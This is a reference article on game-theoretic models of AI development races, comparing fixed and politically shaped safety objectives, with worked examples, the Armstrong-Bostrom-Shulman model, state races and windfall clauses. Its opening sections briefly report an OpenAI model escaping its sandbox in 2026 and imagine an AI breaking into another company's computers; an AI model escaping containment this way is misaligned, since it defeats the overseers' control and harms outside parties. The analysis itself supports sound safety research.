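# Fixed and Politically Shaped Safety Objectives in Models of AI Development

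## What a safety objective is and what it means for one to be fixed

Models of AI development are simplified accounts, usually mathematical, of how companies and governments choose between building powerful AI systems quickly and building them safely. Researchers use them to forecast how much work will go into preventing accidents and misuse, and to estimate how a new law or treaty would change that amount. Every such model needs an assumption about what the companies and governments want. Most modellers keep these wants fixed throughout the model. Others, many drawing on political science and environmental economics, let them change as the model runs, through elections, lobbying, public reaction or argument.

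Suppose an AI system breaks out of its test environment and into another company's computers, the press covers the scandal for weeks, and the developer doubles its safety budget the following year. The directors may have come to care more about harm to outsiders. They may care as much as before but now think such harm is more likely. Or their concern and their estimate of the risk may both be unchanged, but the company now faces lawsuits. The larger budget is consistent with all three explanations, but they lead to different forecasts. The company will probably keep spending after the lawsuits end if its directors care more about harm, but probably not if it only feared the lawsuits.

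### Values, beliefs and constraints

The budget is one measure of *safety investment*, the share of effort, money, computing power or time that an actor spends on reducing risk instead of advancing capability. Because it is a share, the developer's safety investment has not risen if its total spending also doubled that year. Safety investment is also hard to express in a single unit. In 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did something close to the imagined case. After an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), the company paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. By OpenAI's own figure, which Constantin (2026) gave in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, the new monitoring took about a fifth more computing power. Anthropic, which makes the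 Claude models, stepped up its own safety work that November. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks and used the time to move technical employees onto safety projects. There is no agreed way to convert six weeks into a percentage of computing power, so a modeller who uses one number for safety has already made a judgement about how to compare them.

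The *safety objective* is the weight an actor puts on avoiding AI harm relative to speed, profit or advantage over rivals. It can't be inferred from a budget alone, because spending also depends on the actor's beliefs and constraints. A belief is what the actor takes to be true, such as how likely a disaster is or what a rival will do next. A constraint limits the actor's options or puts a price on them, as a law, a fine, a shortage of engineers or impatient shareholders might. As Rosenberg (2009) put it in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, preferences determine choice together with expectations. The economist Samuel Bowles gives an example in *Endogenous Preferences* (1998). He takes aspirin because he dislikes pain, believes that aspirin relieves it, and believes that the object in front of him is aspirin. His wish for the pill is an *induced preference*,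 a preference over actions that follows from deeper goals plus beliefs and constraints. It can disappear if his beliefs change, even if he dislikes pain as much as before.

The explanations can predict exactly the same choice. Suppose the developer's directors count a disaster as a loss of 10 points and put its chance at 5% if they go fast. Going fast then carries an expected loss of 0.5 points. That total rises to 2.5 if they come to count the disaster as a loss of 50, or if they still count it as 10 but now put the chance at 25%. It also rises to 2.5 if, with both numbers unchanged, a new legal penalty adds an expected cost of 2 points. Directors who respond only to the total will make the same choice in all three cases.

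A developer's stated motive may not show whether its values or its beliefs changed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no incident prompted the delay and that "we undertook it proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). This suggests a change of values, but people also adopt a higher standard when they learn that a danger is closer than they thought. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* noted that weeks earlier the non-profit METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. The company had also just listed on the stock market, and Scripps News described pressure to manage Wall Street's expectations. If that pressure favoured speed, the delay is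 somewhat better evidence of changed values or beliefs than of changed constraints, but it does not distinguish a change in values from a change in beliefs.

David Robinson, a departing OpenAI employee who had worked on safety transparency, called the company's approach reactive, meaning that it fixes problems only once they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. If he is right, this approach is enough to explain extra safety work after an incident, without any change in the company's values.

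### Fixed objectives, shaped objectives and equilibrium

The modeller sets an *exogenous*, or fixed, objective before the model starts, and nothing inside the model can change it. An *endogenous*, or shaped, objective forms inside the model through politics, experience or argument. In *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences*, for example, people's attitudes to risk form through their exposure to market risks, so the extent of the market affects how cautious they are. Behaviour can still change under a fixed objective. Beliefs can update, governments can pass laws, and a developer can double its safety budget.

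To turn objectives into a forecast, most modellers look for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices where no actor can gain by changing only its own choice. For example, suppose two developers, A and B, can each be careful or fast. The payoffs below are invented and do not yet include the risk of disaster. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
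| **A fast** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A developer that goes fast subtracts the expected loss it counts from its payoff. When both count the starting figure of 0.5, each does better by going fast whatever the other does (3.5 against 3 if the rival is careful, 1.5 against 0 if the rival is fast). Both therefore go fast and get 1.5 each, although each would get 3 if both were careful. When both count 2.5, each does better by being careful whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium has both careful. If the scandal moves only A to 2.5 while B stays at 0.5, A becomes careful, B stays fast, and A's payoff falls to 0.

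In the middle range, both developers going fast and both being careful are equilibria. At an expected loss of 1.5, for example, going fast is worse than being careful against a careful rival (2.5 against 3) but better against a fast one (0.5 against 0). Two developers could therefore move from fast to careful because each came to expect the other to do so, with no change in their values, the estimated danger or the law. Their preference for going fast was an induced preference that depended on a belief about the rival. Anyone who infers a change in values from a change in conduct also has to rule out a change in that belief.

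### Feedback, deliberation, bargaining and voting

Politics can enter such a model in several distinct ways. *Political feedback* is the loop by which AI outcomes and policies change what voters, lobbies and officials demand next. If the scandal produces a law requiring outside audits, firms may form to do the audits and then lobby to keep the law. Political demand has then shifted, even if nobody has been persuaded of anything. Feedback can also work by changing people's values. Bowles cites the economist Albert Hirschman's view that a principal purpose of public laws is to stigmatise antisocial behaviour and so influence what citizens value, whereas economists tend to think only of raising its cost.

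*Deliberation* is an exchange of reasons that can change the participants' beliefs or values. Przeworski (2012), in *Deliberation and Ideological Domination*, defines it as discussion intended to change the preferences on which people decide how to act. He calls it political when it leads to a decision that binds a community. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* also requires publicity, meaning that people must give their reasons in public and the audience must be able to understand them. This requirement rules out Rousseau's picture of citizens who reflect alone and then vote in the assembly.

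When the developer's board meets after the scandal, its members could vote, bargain or deliberate. If they vote, they count the preferences they already had. If they bargain, the head of product might accept a larger safety team in return for an earlier launch. Her preferences would stay the same, and the terms would depend on who could hold out longer. If they deliberate, an engineer's account of the break-in might convince her that she had misjudged the danger. Even then, her safety objective may not have changed. She would have revised a belief, and her new view of the budget would follow from it, so a modeller could represent that meeting with fixed objectives.

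### The case for holding preferences fixed

The classic defence of fixed preferences is Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). The title is Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes", which they take to mean that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, stay the same from year to year and are the same for everyone. When behaviour differs between people or changes over time, they argue, economists should keep looking for a difference in prices or incomes. They object to explanations based on changing tastes because these bring "endless degrees of freedom". An analyst who can alter tastes at will can fit any behaviour without explaining it.

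Stigler and Becker hold fixed people's preferences for the things they produce with market goods, time and skill, rather than for the goods themselves. For example, someone who listens to a lot of music comes to listen to more of it. Stigler and Becker attribute this to the listener's growing skill, whereas the usual explanation is a growing taste for music. With more skill, each hour yields more appreciation, so the effective price of appreciation falls. Whether the listener spends more hours on music depends on how strongly demand for appreciation responds to the lower price.

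The same reasoning applies to the developer. After the scandal it hires specialists and builds monitoring tools, which make each further reduction in risk cheaper. Even if its objective stays the same, its safety spending rises if it buys proportionately more risk reduction than the price has fallen, and falls if it buys proportionately less. Cheaper safety is therefore another rival explanation for the doubled budget, and a modeller who let values change freely would probably never have looked for it.

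Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and that the choice between fixed and changing tastes has to rest on which assumption yields more useful results. They list phenomena that the thesis cannot yet explain, including inflation and the failure to hold blood banks responsible for the quality of their blood. They also leave out the literature on attitudes to risk, which they call one of the richest sources of ad hoc assumptions about tastes. This omission is a problem when applying their thesis to AI safety, because the weight an actor puts on avoiding a rare catastrophe is very close to an attitude to risk.

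### The case against

Bowles argues that markets and other economic institutions shape what people value, so an analyst who ignores this can neither predict a new policy's effects accurately nor judge them coherently. He counts a change in behaviour as a change in preferences only if people carry the new preference into situations other than the one that produced it. This suggests checking whether the new penalties have changed the developer's preferences by looking at how it treats systems the penalties do not cover, or at what it does after a legislature repeals them.

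Some of his evidence meets that standard. Robert Karasek followed Swedish workers from 1968 to 1974, when employers were redesigning many jobs. Workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics, and the finding was significant in eight of nine subgroups. Bowles also describes an experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer in which groups of five could contribute to a common pot. In the ordinary game, each player does best by giving nothing. Some groups first played a version in which each player did best by giving everything. All the groups then played the ordinary game for seven rounds. Among the groups that could talk, those that had played the changed version first gave significantly less than the others and said that fairness guided them less.

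If that result applies to companies, it matters for proposals such as strict liability, under which a company pays for harm whether or not it was at fault. Supporters want strict liability to force AI companies to take safety seriously. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, lists drawbacks unrelated to values, such as a possible curb on open-source AI. If a company's safety objective is fixed, a penalty adds to its existing concern for safety. On Bowles's view, the penalty could also reduce that concern. However, a laboratory game with five players is weak evidence about corporations, and the later evidence on incentives is mixed. Sethi, in *Sam Bowles on Endogenous Preferences*, notes that modest cash payments raised vaccination rates in Sweden, while a randomised trial in the United States found negative effects among already hesitant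 people.

Bowles, for his part, concedes that the fixed premise "has much to recommend it" because it gives analysts a common framework, expresses a healthy distrust of attempts to re-engineer people's minds, and blocks ad hoc explanation. He also admits that little of his evidence would convince a confirmed sceptic, and that nobody knows how long acquired traits last after the environment that produced them is gone. He denies only that the premise is realistic, and points out that Becker himself claimed in a 1995 magazine column that the American welfare system "corrupts the values transmitted to children".

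Bowles's own formal model also shows that a model that lets objectives change must hold something else fixed. Two cultural traits compete in a population, and each spreads according to its payoff and how common it already is. In equilibrium, when their shares stop changing, a trait with a lower payoff can survive because people copy the majority. But Bowles still takes as given who meets whom, the payoffs from each encounter and how strongly people conform.

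Both papers are mainly about individuals, but a developer or a government is a group. A group's objective can change without any member changing their mind, such as when a director leaves, new shareholders arrive or an election replaces a minister. Even if Stigler and Becker are right about every person involved, the weight the organisation places on safety could still change. A defender of fixed tastes might answer that membership can be modelled as another constraint. That is fair, but the organisation's objective would then change within the model, which is all that "endogenous" requires.

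### The modeller's task

It is sensible to start with a baseline in which objectives are fixed, usually a race model, where developers trade speed against safety. The modeller then changes the objective by hand to see which results depend on it. In the two-by-two example, where both developers count the same expected loss, raising that loss from 0.2 to 0.8 changes nothing because both still go fast, but raising it from 0.8 to 1.2 creates a second equilibrium. It is worth deciding what may move the objective only where the results change, and this requires a named mechanism, such as feedback from policy, deliberation or, for governments, one of the theories of how states form their preferences. The modeller next tests that mechanism against evidence that could distinguish a change in values from a change in beliefs or penalties, such as conduct where the penalties do not apply. Finally, the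 modeller runs the fixed and shaped versions on the same policy and compares the safety investment each predicts.

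## Building a baseline model with fixed objectives

Most race models with fixed objectives descend from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It describes several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can each go faster by taking fewer precautions. Recent work such as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) still cites its basic mechanism, in which a large prize for finishing first weakens the incentive to be safe. The model is simple enough that readers can see exactly where the teams' objectives affect the prediction.

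### How the race works

Each of n teams has a capability, c, which measures how good it is at building AI. Capabilities are random, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. For example, a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.6 scores 0.3 and loses to a team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.4.

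The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the less careful team in this example, which wins the race, has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. Only the winner's safety matters, because no other team switches on an AI.

The teams' fixed objectives are their payoffs. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e is *enmity*, or how much less a team values a rival's safe win than its own. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while one with e = 1 sees a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

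The maximum μ determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops all its precautions gains at most one point of score. That point rarely makes up for a gap in capability when μ is 10, but it always does when μ is 0.1.

### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues solve for the race's equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know.

In the *no information* case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the team gains εes/μ.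 But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to fail, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). If that value is above 1, every team chooses total safety.

With *private information*, each team knows only its own capability. More capable teams take more care, with each team choosing a level of care s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The most capable team always wins, so the winner is reckless only when every team has low capability.

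With *public information*, every team knows every capability. The most capable team again wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, written Δ (delta). The winner's safety is

s = Δ/e

or 1 if the lead is at least as large as e. This comes from the runner-up's choice. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up could overtake by dropping just below 0.4, for an expected payoff of about 0.4. Staying behind would be worth only half of 0.6, or 0.3, so the runner-up would overtake. If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, the runner-up has to drop just below 0.2 to overtake, which is worth about 0.2, and staying behind is worth half of 0.4, also 0.2. It no longer gains by competing. The leader therefore picks the highest safety level at which overtaking doesn't pay.

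### What more teams, enmity and information do to risk

The table gives the probability of disaster from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, with μ set to 1.5.

| Teams and enmity | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

More enmity makes the race more dangerous under all three information assumptions. More teams also make it more dangerous with no information or public information, but with private information they can make it safer. At e = 0.5 and μ = 1.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 33% to 58%. At μ = 6, the same change lowers it from about 2% to about 0.5%, because only low-capability teams take risks and the most capable of five teams is unlikely to be one of them.

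The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* overstates the paper's result about information. According to the abstract, danger increases the more the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. The no-information case is the safest, but whether private or public information is safer depends on enmity. In the table, public information is slightly safer than private information at e = 0.5. A modeller who wants to use this model to argue for secrecy therefore needs to estimate enmity first.

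Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity (e) as something people can reduce by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries or merging projects. But they have no equation for how trust-building lowers e, or for how a long race might raise it. To represent either change, the modeller has to choose a new value of e and solve the model again.

### A worked example

This example is original to this reference. It leaves out differences in capability and assigns disaster a separate loss. Two developers, A and B, each split one unit of effort between speed, x, and safety, s = 1 − x. A developer's chance of winning is its speed divided by the total speed, so speeds of 0.4 and 0.2 give chances of two-thirds and one-third. The winner's system avoids disaster with probability s.

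A safe win of one's own is worth 1, a safe rival win is worth 1 − e, and a disaster is worth −D to both developers, whoever causes it. D is *internalised harm*, the loss an actor itself counts if a disaster happens, measured against a safe win worth 1. If p is A's chance of winning, A's expected payoff is

p[s(A) − D(1 − s(A))] + (1 − p)[(1 − e)s(B) − D(1 − s(B))]

To find the symmetric equilibrium, suppose both developers have speed x and A adds a small amount ε.

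1. A's chance of winning rises by ε/(4x), the rate at which x(A)/(x(A) + x(B)) grows when the two speeds are equal.
2. Winning instead of losing is worth e(1 − x) to A. The two systems are equally safe, so the chance of disaster is the same either way and D cancels out.
3. A wins half the time, and its extra speed makes disaster more likely in those cases by ε. Each such disaster costs it the win, worth 1, and the harm, D. The expected cost is therefore ε(1 + D)/2.

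In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so e(1 − x) = 2x(1 + D), which gives

x = e/(e + 2 + 2D)

A's payoff has a single peak as its own speed varies, so a larger change would not help it either.

| Enmity e | Internalised harm D | Speed x | Safety s | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

In the first row, each developer would get almost 0.5 if both slowed to nearly zero, but neither will slow down alone because the other would then almost certainly win. Each developer also speeds up slightly when the other does. If B raised its speed to 0.6 for its own reasons, A's best reply would rise from 0.33 to about 0.38.

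The second and third rows have the same safety investment, 0.80, but different objectives. In the second, the developers are mild rivals who count no harm beyond losing the prize. In the third, they are bitter rivals who also dread a disaster. An observer therefore could not infer the developers' objectives from their safety investment alone.

The race has only three outcomes (a safe win, a safe rival win and a disaster), so behaviour depends only on where the rival's win falls between the other two. A rival's win is worth e less than a safe win, and a disaster is worth 1 + D less. Any two pairs of e and D with the same ratio, e/(1 + D), therefore give the same speed. Armstrong and colleagues can set the value of a disaster to 0 without losing anything, as long as they read e as this ratio.

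Keeping e and D separate is still useful because different events change them. A treaty might lower e, while a frightening accident might raise D, and D has to be separate in versions where it changes with public opinion. The two pairs also respond differently to some changes. If D rises by 1 for both, safety goes to 0.89 for the mild rivals and 0.86 for the bitter ones. If enmity halves instead, safety goes to 0.89 for both, so that change would not help an observer tell the pairs apart.

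The directions of the effects in the table are more useful than the levels, which are not forecasts. With e between 0 and 1 and D at 0 or above, safety in this example never falls below two-thirds, but this is not evidence that real developers spend two-thirds of their effort on safety. The minimum results from two assumptions made for convenience, that the chance of disaster equals the share of effort spent on speed and that a small advantage in speed gives only a small advantage in the race. If the chance of winning depended on the squares of the speeds, safety at e = 1 and D = 0 would fall from 0.67 to 0.50.

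### Races between states

One of the main subjects of *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) is how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. Its model keeps Armstrong and colleagues' scores and payoffs, but the racers are two states seeking a dangerous military technology, and luck affects who wins. The chance of winning depends on the gap between the two scores and on a number m, called *decisiveness*. When m is 0, each state is equally likely to win, and when m is very large, the higher score almost certainly wins. In that limit, the leader's safety is again Δ/e. The runner-up's is (1 − e)Δ/e, which is just low enough to match the leader's score.

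More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety produces a larger gain in the chance of winning. Decisiveness also affects whether public or private information is safer. With public information, two states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but both cut safety sharply if they learn they are close. In one set of calculations, with e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public information is safer below a decisiveness of about 6 and private information is safer above it. The risk also grows if the eventual loser runs dangerous tests too, since each state then bears only part of the consequences of its carelessness.

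In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a state takes more risk when it believes it is behind but can't see its rival's true position. They illustrate this with the Cold War missile race. In the 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile programme, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States then built missiles rapidly, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. By contrast, most states that could build nuclear weapons have stayed out of the nuclear arms race, where the gap is large and public.

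These cases show that the mechanism is plausible, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate the model, and there is only one case for each combination of gap size (small or large) and information (private or public). Another of their examples, the Manhattan Project, fits the model less well. Fear of a German atomic bomb helps explain why the United States accepted the project's risks, but Emery-Xu and colleagues note, citing Daniel Ellsberg, that the United States kept taking unnecessary risks after it was apparent that Germany would lose. In a race with fixed objectives, the remaining state should become more careful when its rival drops out. To explain why the United States did not, a modeller would need to add another rival or another goal.

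The objectives in this model are fixed, as they are in Armstrong's. In the main version, a disaster is worth 0 to both states. In an extension, each state draws its own value for a disaster from a given distribution, and Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies would tend to count disasters as worse. A democracy then chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy because it responds to its rival's lower safety, even though its own values are unchanged. The model doesn't explain why a democracy values a disaster as it does, and that value can't change during the race, even after an election.

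*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, adds time to the race. Two states gain knowledge of a technology at random over many periods. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely and with certain success. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. Adding 1 to each payoff gives Armstrong's payoffs, so the objective is the same, and the paper likewise sets it before play begins.

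In the baseline model, the danger depends on how adversarial the rivals are and how capable the laggard is. Consider two rivals with equal knowledge who both plan to wait until the technology is safe. Each has a one-half chance of losing, at a cost of e, so its expected loss is e/2. If one deploys the weaker version now, it ends the race with probability L and escapes that expected loss, but it also causes a disaster with probability δ, at a cost of 1. Waiting is stable only if eL/2 is no larger than δ, so sufficiently bitter rivals with sufficiently effective technology will not wait.

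A state that is behind can win only by deploying at the limit of its knowledge, which is riskier. It does so only when enmity is high and its basic technology has a reasonable chance of working. In that case, according to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up, because it can then compete with a version of the technology that it understands better. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard doesn't take this risk, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

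*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for the prediction about laggards. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, but they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Stafford and colleagues' model rules out such responses by assuming that a state's choice depends only on current levels of knowledge. The experiment therefore suggests that real players also use strategies that the model leaves out. Its results may not carry over from an idealised game to governments.

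Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one example with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each such attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20%, they can settle on a safer equilibrium in which neither does. Safety research that cuts the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the chance that the race ends in disaster. Higher enmity, by contrast, either raises the lowest risk the rivals can reach or leaves it unchanged.

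They conclude that it may be better to reduce enmity, for instance by creating institutions that build trust, than to widen or narrow the gap between rivals. As in Armstrong's model, that policy comes from outside the model. Several newer models also set conditions from outside. For example, the winner's advantage is a given number in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), and firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) race against a safety threshold that rises at a given rate.

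### Changing the stakes by contract

Enmity (e) in these models reflects both values and stakes. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that e can be high because two states are old rivals or the technology is so powerful that losing would be dangerous. Even bitter rivals are unlikely to take great risks over a slightly better fighter jet. A policy could therefore make a race safer by reducing what the loser stands to lose, even if the two sides dislike each other as much as before.

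*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI firms make a legal commitment, before any of them has a serious prospect of enormous profits, to donate part of such profits for the benefit of humanity. Under this *windfall clause*, a firm would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 10%, and 50% above that. The main aims were to cushion job losses, limit inequality and strengthen norms of developing AI for the common good. The clause was not proposed as a way to slow a race.

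Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a windfall clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model, under which the winner donates a fixed share of the prize to good causes. They found that the clause also makes firms safer. A firm values the donations equally whoever makes them, so winning and losing differ only in the part of the prize the winner keeps. This has the same effect on the firm's safety decision as lower enmity, although enmity itself (e), which measures how a firm feels about a rival's success, does not change.

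In the worked example, safety is 0.67 when e = 1 and D = 0. Suppose both developers pledge two-thirds of the prize, and each regards a donated prize as halfway between a prize it keeps and a disaster. A safe win is then worth 2/3 to the winner (1/3 from the share it keeps and 1/3 from the donation), and a rival's safe win is worth 1/3, all from the donation. The rival's win is now halfway between the developer's own safe win and a disaster, as it is when e = 0.5, so safety rises to 0.80. This is a third way to reach 0.80, and it requires no change in the developers' values. If a court voided the contract, safety would return to 0.67.

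Both developers would also want to sign this contract, because it raises each one's expected payoff from 0.33 to 0.40. A safer race is worth more to them than the profit they give up. Bova and colleagues find the same in many of their cases. With two firms, e = 0.5 and μ = 2, firms gain from pledging the entire prize as long as they consider a donation at most 40% as bad as a disaster. They are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous, because they then gain more from safety. Firms that already know each other's capabilities usually still want a clause, so those that signed early are less likely to try to leave. Each firm might prefer to let the others sign, so Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only if every competitor has joined.

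The result depends heavily on how much the firms pledge, and the pledges in the original proposal are much smaller than these examples assume. In a case from O'Keefe and colleagues, a firm that earns $5 trillion in profits in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion, would owe about $488 billion, or just under 10% of those profits. In the earlier worked example, with donations valued as before, a 10% pledge by both developers raises safety only from 0.67 to 0.68, so a schedule designed to share wealth may do very little to slow a race.

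The same is probably true of the pledges companies have made so far. In 2026, ahead of its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund if stockholders approved. With earlier commitments, the company put the total dedicated to the public good at roughly 20% of its shares, according to Boston 25 News' *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*. Even if every rival matched the full 20% and the pledges worked like a windfall clause, safety in the worked example would reach only 0.69. Anthropic's pledge also does not depend on what its rivals do.

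Enforcement is another problem. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that firms could avoid paying through loopholes or accounting, or break their commitments outright. Bova and colleagues add that a firm with transformative AI might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. If developers expect the winner not to pay, the clause doesn't change the stakes they perceive, and they will race as if it did not exist.

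## Checking which current predictions depend on the objective assumed

A windfall clause changes what developers stand to lose. A modeller can also raise D, which represents how much developers mind a disaster, and solve the model again to see which predictions would still hold if developers' values changed. Four models from 2025 and 2026 are worth testing this way because each makes a firm prediction about how competing developers will behave. The prediction depends heavily on D in three of them, but in the fourth, D does not affect when developers deploy because of what the model assumes about the rival.

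### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* want only profit. At every moment each chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability A is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or of public institutions, rises at a fixed rate g, somewhere between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. When the more capable firm is a distance z above it, a disaster arrives at the rate

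λ₀ + φ(z)

where λ₀ is a possible jump in danger at the threshold and φ never falls as the distance grows. Pausing does not end the danger until the threshold catches up. Before any disaster, firm i earns profit at the rate

exp(αA(i) − βA(j))

so its own progress raises its profits and its rival's progress lowers them, with α larger than β. Each firm discounts future profits at a rate r. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good and costs them nothing else.

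Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant, λ. If both firms race instead of keeping level with the threshold, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), and in return they face the hazard λ. A firm that slows down alone gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing and eating into its profits. This produces three regions:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no equilibrium keeps them at the threshold.
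- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

When the hazard grows with distance, the same cutoffs apply to the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount.

With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, two firms tied at the threshold would each get 0.40 if both pace and about 0.34 if both race, measured against their current rate of profit. But a firm with a small lead does slightly worse by slowing down than by racing if its rival will never slow down. Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects its rival to do, as in the two-by-two game.

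A footnote in the paper says what happens if the firms count some of society's losses: pacing becomes easier to support, and the firms always race in fewer cases. The size of the effect is easy to work out for a constant hazard. Let a disaster cost a firm its future profits plus D times what safe pacing would have been worth to it from then on. Racing together now beats pacing together only if λ is below

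(1 − g)(α − β)/(1 + D)

In the numerical example, raising D from 0 to 1 reduces the lower cutoff from 0.5 to 0.25 and the upper one from 1 to about 0.45. The prediction at a hazard of 0.48 therefore reverses, even though the technology and the market are unchanged. Firms that count only profit (D = 0) cannot sustain pacing, while firms with D = 1 cannot sustain permanent racing.

Counting more harm works like a higher hazard in this model, and a higher hazard favours pacing. More patient firms and a faster-rising threshold also favour pacing. Conversely, research that makes advanced systems less dangerous without making the threshold rise faster can cause the firms to return to racing. Stafford and colleagues reached a similar result with a different model.

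Secrecy makes pacing harder. In another version of the model, a firm's new capabilities become visible, profitable and dangerous only when it deploys them, after a lag. A firm that secretly races during that lag gains a lasting lead before its rival can respond. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails whatever the lag, and above the upper cutoff it can hold at any lag. Between the cutoffs, it holds only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above and a constant hazard, the longest lag at which pacing holds is about 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9 but only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6, where one unit is the time a racing firm takes to add one unit of capability. This limit also depends on the firms' objective. At a hazard of 0.6, it would be 0.28 if D were 0.25, about three times as long. Evaluators such as METR, working inside the companies, could shorten the actual lag.

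Delay in seeing rivals' decisions is also dangerous in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion model where a firm that stops developing can never restart and the risk disappears once every firm has stopped. If firms see each other's decisions immediately, they stop somewhere between the point where a monopolist would stop and the higher point where a firm would stop if it wrongly believed that its rival's technology was frozen. If they see a rival stop only after a delay, they can go past the higher point.

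### How many firms race, and for what

More rivals can lead firms to race for a prize that is no longer worth winning. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide resources between speed and safety while competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first, and safety lowers the chance of what they call doom. Splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed and makes doom more likely once AGI arrives.

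In the model by Dziuda and her co-authors, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. She and her co-authors think this may be why some AI executives warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions on development.

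The running example shows how such a number can arise and how it depends on D. In its basic form, winning is always worth something, because the developers keep enough safety. But suppose there are N bitter rivals (e = 1) and the chance of winning depends on the squares of their speeds, which makes a small lead count for more. The equilibrium speed is then

x = 2(N − 1)/(2(N − 1) + N(1 + D))

A win is worth 1 − x − Dx to the winner. This is negative when D is above 1 and N is above 2D/(D − 1).

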